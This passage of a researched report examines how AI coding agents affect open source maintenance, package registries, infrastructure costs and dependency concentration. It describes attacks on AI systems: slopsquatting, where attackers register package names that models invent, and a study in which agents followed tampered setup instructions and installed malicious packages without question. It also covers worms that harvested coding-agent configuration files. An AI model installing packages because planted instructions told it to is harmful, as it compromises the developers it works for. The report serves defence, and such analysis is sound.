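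Each agent has one job, which makes it easier to test and to correct when it fails. Grammel and Dodds follow one request through the system, from a user who wanted to block certain websites from an AI model's web searches:

1. One agent classified the issue as a feature request.
2. A second wrote a short program to confirm that the feature was missing, then drafted a specification.
3. A third wrote the feature, ran a real search to check that the blocked site was unreachable, and opened a pull request.
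4. A fourth reviewed the change for side effects and compatibility.
5. Grammel read the evidence and the code, and merged it.
6. The system prepared versions for two older releases, and Grammel merged those too.

The agents run code that strangers may have influenced through an issue or a link, so an attacker could try to make them leak passwords or add malicious code. Vercel runs each agent in an isolated environment with only the credentials its task needs, and a person has to approve every merge.

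After about four weeks, the agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests merged each week. Open issues fell 17%, from 1,022 to 844, and open bugs fell about 25%. Users of older versions also began to get fixes that the team had often skipped because they were too much trouble to adapt.

These figures come from Vercel, which sells the services the system runs on. The agents closed more than 75% of the issues closed in July, but an issue can be closed without being solved. Grammel and Dodds don't say what happened to the backlog of pull requests or how much staff time it took to build and run the system. Still, a project that was receiving over 100 issues a month ended up with fewer open than before, which is more than most measures against slop have been shown to achieve.

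The system saves reviewing time mainly because the team knows its own agents. In a video quoted by MacManus, Grammel explained that the team comes to trust an agent once it has a record of fixing a particular kind of bug. A stranger's agent has no such record. Astro, a framework for building websites, has a similar system. It reproduces bugs and asks the user who reported the bug to confirm that the proposed fix works before a maintainer looks at it. Astro's creator, Fred Schott, said that for five years issues had arrived faster than the team could handle them, and that this changed within six months.

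### Better patches from outside

Agents can also help a maintainer who has no company behind the project. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he writes that the early AI-written fixes he found in people's forks covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, he says, the fixes he receives have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right.

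SwiftTerm's maintainer used to get bug reports that he might fix if he had a free evening. Now many users send a detailed pull request instead. Even when the code needs more work, he learns that someone had a real problem and gets a place to start. His experience differs greatly from that of projects where the merge rate for one-time contributors has fallen. SwiftTerm is a specialised library, so the people who send changes probably use it themselves.

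De Icaza runs two AI code reviews before he reads a patch line by line. He says they find design faults and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace, and he pays for them himself because not every contributor can afford the best models. If a contributor disappears, he can finish an important fix on his own. Like Lamb at DataFusion, he still gets unedited AI replies to his comments, and he writes that even an occasional one can fill a maintainer with rage.

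He has also faced access limits as a contributor. The game engine Godot rejected a small bug fix from him after he disclosed how he had used AI. The fix was one of 60 to 80 improvements his team had made to its own copy of the engine, and he says such fixes now tend to stay in that copy.

### Reviving neglected projects

Maintainers often neglect a project because they don't have enough free time to catch up. In 2023, Ben Balter made only seven commits to his WordPress plugin for managing documents. In *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026), he writes that agents have since taken over the tedious work on the 15-year-old plugin and that he enjoys maintaining it again. He learned how to work with an agent after four failed attempts. He advises others to read every change and make the decisions themselves.

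Julien Déramond maintains about ten repositories in his spare time, including the web design toolkit Bootstrap, which he co-maintains. He explains in *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents* (Déramond, 2026) that agents have done most of the work on them since October 2026. One agent plans the work and hands it to the others. He gets one question at a time because his reviewing time is the main limit.

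Reviving someone else's project is harder. *I Used ClaudeCode to Rescue an npm Package with 760K Downloads* describes how a developer ran into a bug in license-checker, a tool that lists the licences of a program's dependencies, and used an agent to help with a fork. The package had more than 760,000 downloads a week and 96 open issues, but nobody had changed its code since January 2019. An agent can make this kind of repair much less work, but it can't publish the result under the original name without the owner's permission. Programs that depend on license-checker will keep installing the old code until their developers switch to the fork.

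These accounts come from people for whom agents worked well, and people who tried them and gave up are less likely to write about it. No study has counted how many dormant projects agents have brought back, or how many stay active after the first burst of work. If revivals are common, agents could increase the supply of usable open source software by reducing the work of upkeep, even without new maintainers.

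## Publishing to package registries: spam, malware and invented names

The developer who forked license-checker can publish the fork under a new name without asking anybody. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish packages on npm or PyPI for free, and that neither registry normally has a person review a newcomer's first upload. A name goes to whoever claims it first. Until July 2026, npm also ran a package's setup scripts as soon as someone installed it. Some packages need these scripts to configure themselves for a particular machine, but malware could use them to run before the developer used any of the package's code.

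These rules let the author of the date package release a fix the same evening, but they also let one person with a short script publish thousands of packages a day.

### New packages in 2025 and 2026

A raw count of new packages mixes useful tools with experiments that their authors abandon within a week. It also includes spam, which people publish for gain that doesn't depend on anyone using it, and malware, which harms whoever installs it.

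PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, or about 11,000 a month. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found more than 25,000 in March 2026 alone, nearly twice as many as in March 2025. The article originally asked why AI hadn't produced a visible surplus of new software, and a later update added the March figure. Spam and malware caused some earlier spikes on PyPI, so a single high month isn't strong evidence of a lasting rise.

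Releases, which include new versions of existing packages, have grown more slowly. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026) found in May that weekly releases were up 30% since 2025. New projects would grow faster than releases if many people published a package once or twice and then stopped updating it. In total, piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 8.2 million versions in March, and PyPI reported roughly 9.9 million later in the year.

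npm doesn't seem to have official monthly figures. The best available figures come from Socket, a company that sells package scanning and keeps its own copy of the registry. In *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, Staltz (2026) counted all new packages and, separately, those with at least 100 downloads a week.

| New packages per month | Source | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, all projects | PyPI; *So where are all the AI apps?* | About 11,000 (2025 average) | Over 25,000 (March) |
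| npm, all packages | Staltz, of Socket | About 40,000 (second half of 2025) | About 100,000 (May) |
| npm, at least 100 weekly downloads | Staltz, of Socket | About 3,000 (mid-2025) | Over 10,000 (by May) |

Staltz calls the packages in the last row "real and reusable", but downloads don't always mean that people use a package. Companies such as Socket download every package to scan it, and an author's own automated builds can download a package many times. Staltz also accepts that some authors may have inflated their download counts. The chart sorts packages by when they first appeared and seems to use their current downloads. If so, it leaves out older packages that people used but later dropped, which makes recent months look better. Still, about one new package in ten passed the threshold in 2026, compared with about one in thirteen in mid-2025, so the growth doesn't seem to consist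 only of packages that nobody installs.

To estimate AI's part in the growth, Staltz looked for em dashes in the packages' README files. The share with em dashes rose from about 5% to 30%. Suppose people kept publishing 40,000 packages a month without AI, 5% of them with em dashes. About 47% of the other 60,000 would then need em dashes to bring the overall share to 30%. That is plausible for AI-written text, so AI could well account for most of the growth. But the method can only detect who wrote the README, so it can't distinguish a package that an agent built alone from one that a careful programmer wrote and asked an AI to document.

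Malware is a small share of what people publish. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* quotes a GitHub engineer who wrote in April 2026 that hundreds of the npm packages published each day contain malicious code. He added that wrongly flagging even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. That implies tens of thousands of daily releases, of which very roughly one in a hundred is malware. Earlier in the year, the security company Sonatype counted only about 46 malicious npm packages a day, so it and GitHub probably define or detect malware differently. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025.

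### How tea.xyz rewards flooded npm

Spam can distort these totals far more than malware does. The largest case involved tea.xyz, which pays open source developers in a cryptocurrency. Developers add a small file to link their package to a digital wallet, and tea.xyz pays them according to a score for how much the package appears to contribute to other software. The score rises when other packages depend on theirs.

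Spammers therefore published thousands of useless packages that listed one another as dependencies. OpenSourceMalware describes how circular chains of these packages raised their scores although nobody used them. Sonatype reported 15,000 such packages in April 2024. In November 2025, researchers initially reported roughly 80,000 from 18 accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*. Amazon's researchers had found more than 150,000 by 12 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*. That is nearly four months' worth of new npm packages at the rate Staltz found for late 2025. Burckhardt (2025) writes in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* that npm has since removed up to 150,000 of them.

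The spammers didn't need AI to do this. Their script picked a random name, often an Indonesian food, edited the package's description file, published the package and started again. It published one package every seven seconds, so a single copy could have produced 150,000 in about twelve days. AWS mentions AI only as part of the system that detected the spam. None of these accounts mentions coding agents, and the spam came before the growth in new packages in 2026.

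Burckhardt disagrees with Amazon, which called the campaign self-replicating, and with several news reports that called it a worm, which is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Installing a package didn't run the script, and the script would have crashed if it had. Someone had to start it by hand, from about a dozen accounts created for the purpose. The packages stole nothing, and few developers would have chosen to install them. The campaign mostly harmed the registry, which had to store a huge number of junk packages, and the people who scan the registry, who had to examine them.

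The spam lasted about two years partly because npm didn't limit how fast an account could publish and scanners ignored files that the packages never used (eSecurity Planet, *How 43,000 NPM Spam Packages Hid in Plain Sight for Two Years*). Amazon's researchers eventually found the packages by their predictable names, copied code and circular dependencies. A spammer could use an agent to give each package a sensible name and some working code, which would make the spam much harder to recognise.

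### Packages that models invent

Suppose the online shop's developer asks an AI model how to convert dates, and it recommends a package that has a plausible name but doesn't exist. If she tries to install it, she gets an error. But if an attacker has already asked the model similar questions, noticed the invented name and registered it, her command installs the attacker's code. This attack, called slopsquatting, doesn't require the attacker to contact her or break into anything.

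Spracklen and colleagues published the first large study of invented package names in 2025. They collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of these were each produced by only one of the models.

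Churilov repeated the study in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models. The prompts were programming questions, about half from Stack Overflow and half written by an AI. In November he checked each name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented name |
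|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The best of these models did about as well as the best one in the earlier study, which had a rate of 3.59%. The large gap between commercial and open models has disappeared, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of answers with an invented name partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. All five models invented more names in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier finding.

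The live check also corrected a mistake that probably affects other studies. In Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name a developer uses to install it. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct loading names as invented packages. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The new rates could also be too low because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them.

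Smaller models that people run on their own computers do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages and found invented names in all of them. A DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the packages it named. A version about five times larger invented 13% in Python but 45% in Rust, a less common language. The wording of the request also matters. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found rates of 0–10% for routine coding prompts on local models and 40–73% for prompts designed to elicit invented packages.

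### How often an invented name leads to harm

An invented name is dangerous only if someone registers it. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 (1.1%) appeared on a registry within about six months. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the other 22. Some of those may be useful packages whose authors happened to choose the same name, or names that defenders reserved to keep attackers out.

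These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk:

chance that an answer names a malicious package = share of answers with an invented name × share of invented names that someone registers with malware.

About 2.7% of answers contained an invented name. If only the one known case was malicious, about 1 in 85,000 answers would name a malicious package. If all 22 uninspected packages were malicious too, about 1 in 3,700 would. The risk could be higher because this estimate treats every invented name as equally common, while attackers can choose the names that models repeat most often. It could also be lower because the developer still has to install the package before the registry removes it. Churilov doesn't report any victims.

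An attacker could improve the odds by registering one of the 104 names that all five models invented, which could reach users of several AI companies. However, the registries block some of these names, and four belong to a section of npm that only one organisation can use. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. Churilov's whole experiment cost about $1,160, so finding suitable names isn't expensive.

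Churilov accidentally tested whether publishing invented names helps attackers, when a mistake left the list of names shared by all five models public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names were registered, while 2 of 101 similar unpublished names were. There is therefore no sign that the leak did harm, but the samples were so small that the test could have reliably detected only a rise in the registration rate from about 1% to more than 10%.

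These studies asked models for code without letting them look anything up. A coding agent can do better because it usually tries to install the package, sees an error if the package doesn't exist, and searches for another. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that automatically blocks a nonexistent package before the agent can add it to a project's dependency list. There don't seem to be good measurements yet of how often agents that check a registry still install a package whose name a model invented.

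Checking that a package exists prevents failed installations but not the attack itself, because the check succeeds once an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu therefore add a second check, a program that flags packages that look suspicious based on their name and PyPI record. A waiting period would also help, since an attacker's package is often new.

### Stolen accounts and agents as targets

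An attacker who steals a publisher's account can reach the existing users of its packages without waiting for anyone to choose a new one. This made the Shai-Hulud worm, which first appeared in September 2025, much more dangerous than spam. According to CyberScoop, the worm steals the credentials that developers use to publish, adds itself to every package those credentials can reach, and releases new versions under the real maintainer's name.

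Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, has tracked the later waves. On 19 May 2026, attackers used one maintainer's npm account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. One package, a charting component, has about 1.1 million downloads a week. The attackers gave the malicious versions higher version numbers than the real ones, so that projects set to accept updates would install them automatically. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August a worm called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages, which together have over two billion monthly installs.

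Coding agents are useful to these attackers in several ways. Malware in an April 2026 wave collected configuration files for Claude, which can contain credentials for other services. It also committed files to victims' repositories, including a settings file for Anthropic's coding agent. The commits used the name "claude" and a message about updating dependencies. A maintainer who sees dozens of real commits like these each week could easily miss a false one. Unit 42 found that ChainDrop also used AI coding tools to stay on a machine after infecting it. But the worms steal from any developer's computer, and none of these reports shows that agents caused them to spread.

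Agents can also install malware by following a project's setup instructions. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested agents on projects with altered instructions and found that they installed the named packages without questioning the name, source or version. A person might notice a misspelled name. The same models recognised the attacks when asked to look for them, but didn't use that knowledge during setup. A short security instruction, combined with an automatic check before installation, prevented most of the attacks.

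### What the registries changed

Most of the recent changes are on npm, which GitHub runs. After the first Shai-Hulud attacks, GitHub promised in *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) to let maintainers approve releases before users could install them. It released this feature in May 2026 and added several other controls over the summer, according to its July summary.

| Change in 2026 | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
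|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing: a maintainer approves each release with a two-factor login (May) | Releasing malware through a stolen automated workflow | Projects that haven't turned it on |
| Important accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email or use of a recovery code (June) | Taking over a maintainer's account | Theft of publishing credentials without an account change |
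| npm 12 no longer runs dependencies' install scripts by default (July) | Malware that acts during installation | Malware that acts when a program uses the package |
| GitHub's Dependabot waits three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes (July) | Rapid spread through automatic updates | People and agents that install new versions directly |
| npm scans packages before anyone can install them (July) | Known malware | New or well-hidden malware |

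With staged publishing, an agent can still write and upload a new version of the date package, but the maintainer must approve it before it is released to users. This adds a small task for the maintainer at every release. Since September, maintainers can approve a release only after the malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). The notice recommends giving automated workflows permission to stage releases but not to publish them directly.

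PyPI took some of these steps earlier, introducing trusted publishing in 2023 and making two-factor logins compulsory in January 2024, according to stephane-robert.info. Trusted publishing lets a particular automated workflow publish releases, so the maintainer doesn't have to store a long-lived credential that someone could steal. More than 50,000 PyPI projects had adopted it by the end of 2025, and it accounted for over 20% of that year's uploads. PyPI also flags new names that resemble existing ones and rejects disposable email addresses.

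Trusted publishing can confirm where a release came from, but not that it is safe. On 11 May 2026, attackers got malicious code into the release workflow of TanStack, a family of web development tools, and published 84 malicious files in six minutes. The files carried valid certificates of origin because TanStack's own workflow had built them. The attackers hadn't stolen any credentials beforehand.

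Waiting before installing a new version looks more promising. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. A user who waits three days would therefore avoid most reported malware, provided someone reports it soon after release. This can work even if every user waits, because security companies scan new packages whether or not anyone has installed them. The installer pnpm has imposed a 24-hour delay by default since April 2026. npm has offered a delay since February, but users have to turn it on.

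The results of npm's scanning are less encouraging. In September, the scan let through four packages containing a worm that researchers had documented months earlier (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). The malicious file was identical to the one from the May attack, so it should have been easy to detect. Later that month, another worm spread on npm and PyPI at the same time. It acted when someone ran the code (Antipov, 2026, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*), so blocking install scripts wouldn't have stopped it.

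GitHub hasn't said how much malware the scan catches or how often it blocks legitimate packages. OpenSourceMalware points out that npm was already scanning every release in April, with a person confirming each detection. The new scan typically takes about five minutes, which leaves little time for a person to confirm what it finds. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says that npm can still hold a suspicious package for manual review, and that publishers may be able to appeal a block. False alarms could become more common as agents publish more. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* reports that many vibe-coded packages set off the malware detector its author runs for PyPI.

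The new controls do less to prevent spam and the misuse of invented names than to protect against stolen accounts. The tea.xyz packages contained no overtly malicious code, so a malware scan might have let them through. None of the changes in the table limits how many packages one account can publish. Whoever claims a name first still gets it. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, when someone stages a package that doesn't exist yet, npm immediately publishes an empty placeholder under its name, before anyone has approved the contents.

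## Downloads and automated builds: the cost of shared infrastructure

Registries also have to pay for the servers, bandwidth and staff needed to deliver the packages they accept, while the people who install those packages normally pay nothing. Coding agents add to these costs because they often work on clean machines and trigger a lot of automated testing.

### From one task to thousands of downloads

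Many projects use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the software whenever someone pushes a change. GitHub's version is called Actions. Each test job usually starts on a clean machine so that earlier work can't affect the result, but the job then has to install every dependency again. Many agents also start each task in a clean environment.

Suppose a program installs D packages. An agent works on it in E fresh environments and pushes P times, and each push starts J test jobs. If nothing is stored between installs, then

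downloads = D × (E + P × J).

Say the online shop installs 300 packages. One agent makes a first attempt and three corrections, so it pushes four times, and each push runs the tests on three versions of the JavaScript runtime. That makes 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 installs, or 3,900 downloads. If the developer gives the task to three agents and keeps the best result, the total is 11,700 downloads.

A programmer doing the same job on her laptop would already have the packages. If she tested her work before sending it and pushed only twice, she would cause 1,800 downloads. In this invented example, test jobs account for 12 of the 13 installs, which suggests that they matter more than the agent's own installs. Agents probably add more traffic by taking on more tasks and pushing more often than by installing packages for themselves.

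A cache would prevent most of this traffic by keeping a copy of each downloaded file for reuse. If the agent and the test machines share one, the first install fetches 300 files and the other twelve fetch none, which cuts downloads by 92%. If the cache lasts until the next task, that task fetches only new or changed packages. PyPI (2026) puts caching first among the ways users can help and estimates that it usually takes about six lines of configuration.

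Many companies still don't do this, because they don't pay for the downloads and nobody has a reason to look at a build's traffic when the build works. Large companies can also have many teams downloading the same files in parallel, so Sonatype's *Beyond IPs* recommends that they check for duplicated traffic across their build systems.

### What a download count measures

In the example, one task at one shop gives the date package 13 downloads. Another company with a good cache could run hundreds of tasks and add only one. A package's download count therefore depends on how its users set up their builds as well as how many users it has. If the count doubles, the maintainer can't tell whether she has gained users or one large user has started running more agents.

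Automated use distorted these counts before agents became common. Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main registry for Java. *From Abuse to Alignment* cites Sonatype's earlier finding that 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of the registry's use. An address can belong to a single laptop or a company's whole network, so the 1% may include many people, but the figure still shows that downloads can't be treated as roughly one per user.

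### Who pays for the registries

In *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, puts downloads from package registries at about 10 trillion a year and the costs in the millions of dollars. It links the growing pressure on registries partly to coding agents.

Companies pay for some of the largest registries: Sonatype for Maven Central, GitHub for npm, and Microsoft for NuGet, its .NET registry. Nonprofit foundations run PyPI and crates.io, the Rust registry, and depend on grants, donations and sponsors. Amazon's cloud division has renewed its support for PyPI every year since 2018, and Fastly, Google Cloud and others also donate services. If one of these sponsors left, PyPI would face an emergency migration or a bill of tens of thousands of dollars a month.

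Michael Winser of Alpha-Omega estimated that a registry the size of crates.io, with about 125 billion downloads a year, could cost $5 million to $8 million a year to run, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Don't Have Enough Money To Implement Basic Security*. The estimate excludes any substantial spending on bandwidth and infrastructure. It works out to $40 to $64 per million downloads, or 16 to 25 cents for the shop's 3,900. This average overstates the cost of an extra download, because much of the money would go to security and staff, and those costs don't rise with every install.

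Winser estimates in *Open Source Package Ecosystem* that registries have grown 10 to 100 times while their staff has grown only 2.5 times. If the software scales well, the same team can serve many more downloads, but it also has to remove malware, help users locked out of their accounts and build new security features.

### The registry operators' statement

On 23 September 2025, eight organisations published a joint statement, *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). The signatories included the operators of Maven Central, PyPI, crates.io, the PHP registry Packagist and the code editor extension registry Open VSX, but GitHub did not sign.

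The statement's main complaint is that a few organisations pay for infrastructure that large companies use heavily and rarely support. It attributes wasteful automated use to CI systems, security scanners that download whole sets of dependencies, and short-lived build machines, all of which often run without a cache. It attributes a further rise in this waste to AI agents. Some companies add to the load by using the registries to distribute software that works only with their paid products.

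The signatories proposed three remedies: partnerships in which companies contribute in proportion to their use, paid tiers for heavy users with free access for everyone else, and paid extras such as usage statistics. They called the situation "not (yet) a crisis" but warned that demand for many registries was growing exponentially while sponsorship grew linearly at best.

The operators have an interest in persuading companies to pay, and the statement includes no figures on how much traffic comes from agents. But its argument doesn't depend on those figures, because an uncached download costs the registry the same whether an agent or a person starts it.

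Some of the signatories acted on these ideas in 2026. The Eclipse Foundation launched a paid version of Open VSX with guaranteed service levels for companies, and kept access free for individual developers and open source projects. In May, Sonatype and other registry leaders formed a Linux Foundation working group on shared funding and security, according to Compare the Cloud's *Open source registries hit machine-scale consumption*. Maven Central went furthest by limiting both downloads and publishing.

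### Limits and fees at Maven Central

Maven Central now temporarily blocks users who download too much. Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits* says the limits currently affect only the top few percent of traffic patterns, but the thresholds will fall over time. The first blocks are short, but repeated overuse over days or weeks can lead to blocks of up to 30 days. Sonatype warns that retrying a blocked download usually makes things worse, which is a problem for agents and build scripts that automatically repeat failed commands.

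A limit based on network traffic can also affect people who have done nothing unusual. CI companies run jobs for thousands of customers from a shared set of addresses, so Maven Central can count them all as one very large user. Some customers of Bitrise, which builds mobile apps, ran into the limits over several days in late April and early May (Bitrise, 2026). Builds also failed for customers of CircleCI, another CI company, until Sonatype exempted its addresses (CircleCI, *Investigating — Build failures for jobs pulling dependencies from Maven Central*).

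Exempting a company from the download limit lets its builds run again, but the downloads continue. Sonatype wants to talk directly with companies of this size, which could lead to better caching or a commercial agreement. That seems sensible, because a platform can add one cache for all its customers, while an individual customer may not know about the limit until a build fails.

Publishing on Maven Central is more concentrated than most open source work. Over 90 days, 10% of namespaces (the names under which publishers group their packages) accounted for more than 88% of new files and more than 90% of new storage, according to Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits*. Sonatype set its free limits at about the threshold for the top 10% of organisations, which was then 1,167 files, 78 megabytes or 7 releases a month. An organisation that exceeds the limits has a 30-day grace period before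 Maven Central refuses further releases.

Small projects can exceed these limits too. One developer who makes two releases a year told Fox, Sonatype's chief technology officer, that the limits wouldn't allow even one full release. A library that supports many platforms may need separate files for each one, so its file count is a poor measure of how heavily its author uses the registry. Fox blamed build tools for producing unnecessary files. Open source projects can apply for an exemption, and after complaints Sonatype postponed enforcement from 11 August to 1 October (Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits Enforcement Moved to October 1*).

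Since 1 October, companies have also needed a paid subscription to publish anything that supports a commercial product, however little they publish. Fox argues in Sonatype's *Open Publishing, Commercial Scale* that these companies should help pay for a distribution channel their business relies on. The subscription could raise money for the registry, but because it charges publishers, it gives a company whose agents download the same 300 packages all day no reason to add a cache. That incentive has to come from the download limits.

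### GitHub's shortage of capacity

GitHub couldn't keep up with demand, even though it has paying customers and a parent company with its own cloud. In October 2025 it began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale, as Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* (2026) reports. GitHub said the main reason was a sharp rise in agents' work since the second half of December 2025.

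For each pull request, GitHub has to store the code, check whether it can be merged, start the tests, update the search index and notify people, among other things. When traffic grows quickly, any of the systems that handle these tasks can run out of capacity and slow down the rest.

On 17 August 2026, GitHub had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes that affected logins, pull requests, issues and Actions. Traffic had reached a new peak, and a component in one data centre failed to scale with it, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). Errors in some Copilot services then caused users' software to keep retrying requests, which added traffic while engineers were trying to restore service. An Actions failure on 6 August was also a capacity problem.

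By the time of that account, GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage. By late October, the year's additions had reached 4 million cores, 160 petabytes of storage and 50 terabits per second of network capacity (Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*). Microsoft's Azure cloud carried about 58% of GitHub's load in August, up from 12% in May. Hüber reports in *GitHub* that the company expects to finish the move to Azure in 2027 and also plans to separate storage from computing, which it expects to raise throughput by up to 35 times.

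Some failures had causes other than increased traffic. An incident on 23 April that affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories came from a regression, in which something that used to work stops working. GitHub also admits that its operating practices fell behind the pace of change. Whatever the cause, maintainers can't review or merge while the site is down. In April, Mitchell Hashimoto announced that he was moving Ghostty off GitHub because of the repeated problems.

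### How much of the growth comes from agents

GitHub Actions used 500 million minutes of computing a week in 2023, 1 billion in 2025, and 2.1 billion in one unfinished week in early April 2026, according to Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer (quoted in Willison, 2026). If use had kept doubling every two years from the middle of 2025, it would have been about 1.3 billion minutes a week by April 2026. The actual figure was at least 0.8 billion higher, so by this rough estimate, nearly 40% of that week's use was above the earlier trend.

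Agents probably caused most of this excess, since its timing closely matches their spread. But the estimate could be too high or too low. People were already using AI to write code in 2025, so the earlier trend includes some of AI's effect, and the excess includes anything else that changed in early 2026. A single week may also have been unusual.

GitHub's commit counts are less helpful. The company reported that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, and then reported 7.4 billion for September. If no month before May exceeded 1.4 billion and none from May to August exceeded 2.9 billion, the year to September had at most about 29 billion commits. GitHub's total for that year is 34.3 billion, so its August and October announcements probably counted commits differently, and part of the apparent jump may not be real.

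Registries find it hard to separate agent traffic from other traffic, even roughly. An install command sends much the same requests whether a person, an agent or a test job runs it, and agents trigger many of the test jobs. Sonatype groups traffic by organisation, which helps it find heavy users but not measure how much of their use comes from agents.

Crawlers, programs that automatically copy web pages, are a different source of load. They often collect text and code for training AI models. A project that runs its own code server may offer a page for every file at every point in its history. With 1,000 files and 5,000 commits, that is up to five million pages, and the server may have to build each one on request. Copying the repository once would provide the whole history with far less work, but a crawler that only follows links will request the pages one by one.

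Caching packages doesn't help with crawler traffic, because a crawler may request each page only once. A server can publish a file asking crawlers to stay away, but they can ignore it. It can also limit requests from each address, but this does little against a crawler that uses thousands of addresses. Some projects use programs such as Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing problem before it loads a page. A person hardly notices the delay, but the work adds up for a crawler that requests many pages.

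These defences can also stop an agent that needs one page of documentation to answer a user's question. Its requests can look much like those of a crawler collecting training data, so a project's count of blocked requests may include both. Maven Central handles scraping separately from excessive downloading, and Sonatype notes that the blocks can differ in length.

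## Which packages agents choose, and whether dependence becomes more concentrated

Registries store far more packages than people use. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers had published 840,419 of 13.4 million JavaScript repositories as npm packages, and that only 392,828 projects had ever become a dependency of another project. Across all languages, only about 10.3 million of roughly 125 million GitHub repositories had ever received a star. A small number of projects already accounted for most of the use before coding agents.

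Many of the most popular packages have only one maintainer. Josh Bressers looked at 11.8 million projects in the ecosyste.ms catalogue for Open Source Security (2025) and found that about 7 million had a single maintainer. So did about half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month. The exception was the ten packages with over a billion downloads, nearly all of which had more than one maintainer. About 900,000 people look after the more than four million single-maintainer packages on npm, so many of them are responsible for several. If agents send more users to packages that are already popular, much of the extra responsibility will fall on people who maintain them alone.

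### How a preference could feed on itself

Popular packages appear in more public code, so models train on more examples of them. The models then suggest these packages more often and make fewer mistakes with them. Developers publish code that uses the suggested packages, and later models train on that code. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) warns that this cycle could marginalize new projects.

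Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the competitors' market shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The index is 1 when one package has the whole market, and 0.5 when two share it equally. Suppose there are two date packages, A and B, and people choose A 60% of the time while agents choose it 90% of the time.

| Share of choices that agents make | Package A | Package B | Index |
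|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 0.52 |
| Half | 75% | 25% | 0.625 |
| All | 90% | 10% | 0.82 |

Package A's share increases because agents choose it more often than people do. If agents chose it exactly 60% of the time, as people do, the shares wouldn't change, however many choices agents made. So showing that agents mostly pick popular packages isn't enough to show that they make dependence more concentrated, because people mostly pick popular packages too.

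Agents could also prefer the less popular package, B. If they chose B 90% of the time, the index would fall to 0.50 when they made a fifth of the choices, because the two packages would then be equally popular. As agents made more of the choices, B would take the lead and the index would rise again, reaching 0.82 when agents made all of them.

### What models choose in tests

Twist and colleagues gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library, and collected three answers to each. The models heavily favoured NumPy, a library for numerical work. Judging by the reference solutions, they used it unnecessarily in up to 45% of cases, depending on the model. The models also wrote the initial code for five kinds of project, 100 times per model. For the database project, all eight used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of answers.

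Across the 525 tasks, each model used 32 to 39 different libraries and the reference solutions used 34. The small number therefore mostly reflects the tasks, although the researchers call it a lack of diversity. The evidence on programming languages is stronger. For five projects where speed or control over memory matters, the models chose Python in 58% of cases and never chose Rust, which suits such work better. The models' recommendations were also a poor guide to what they used in code.

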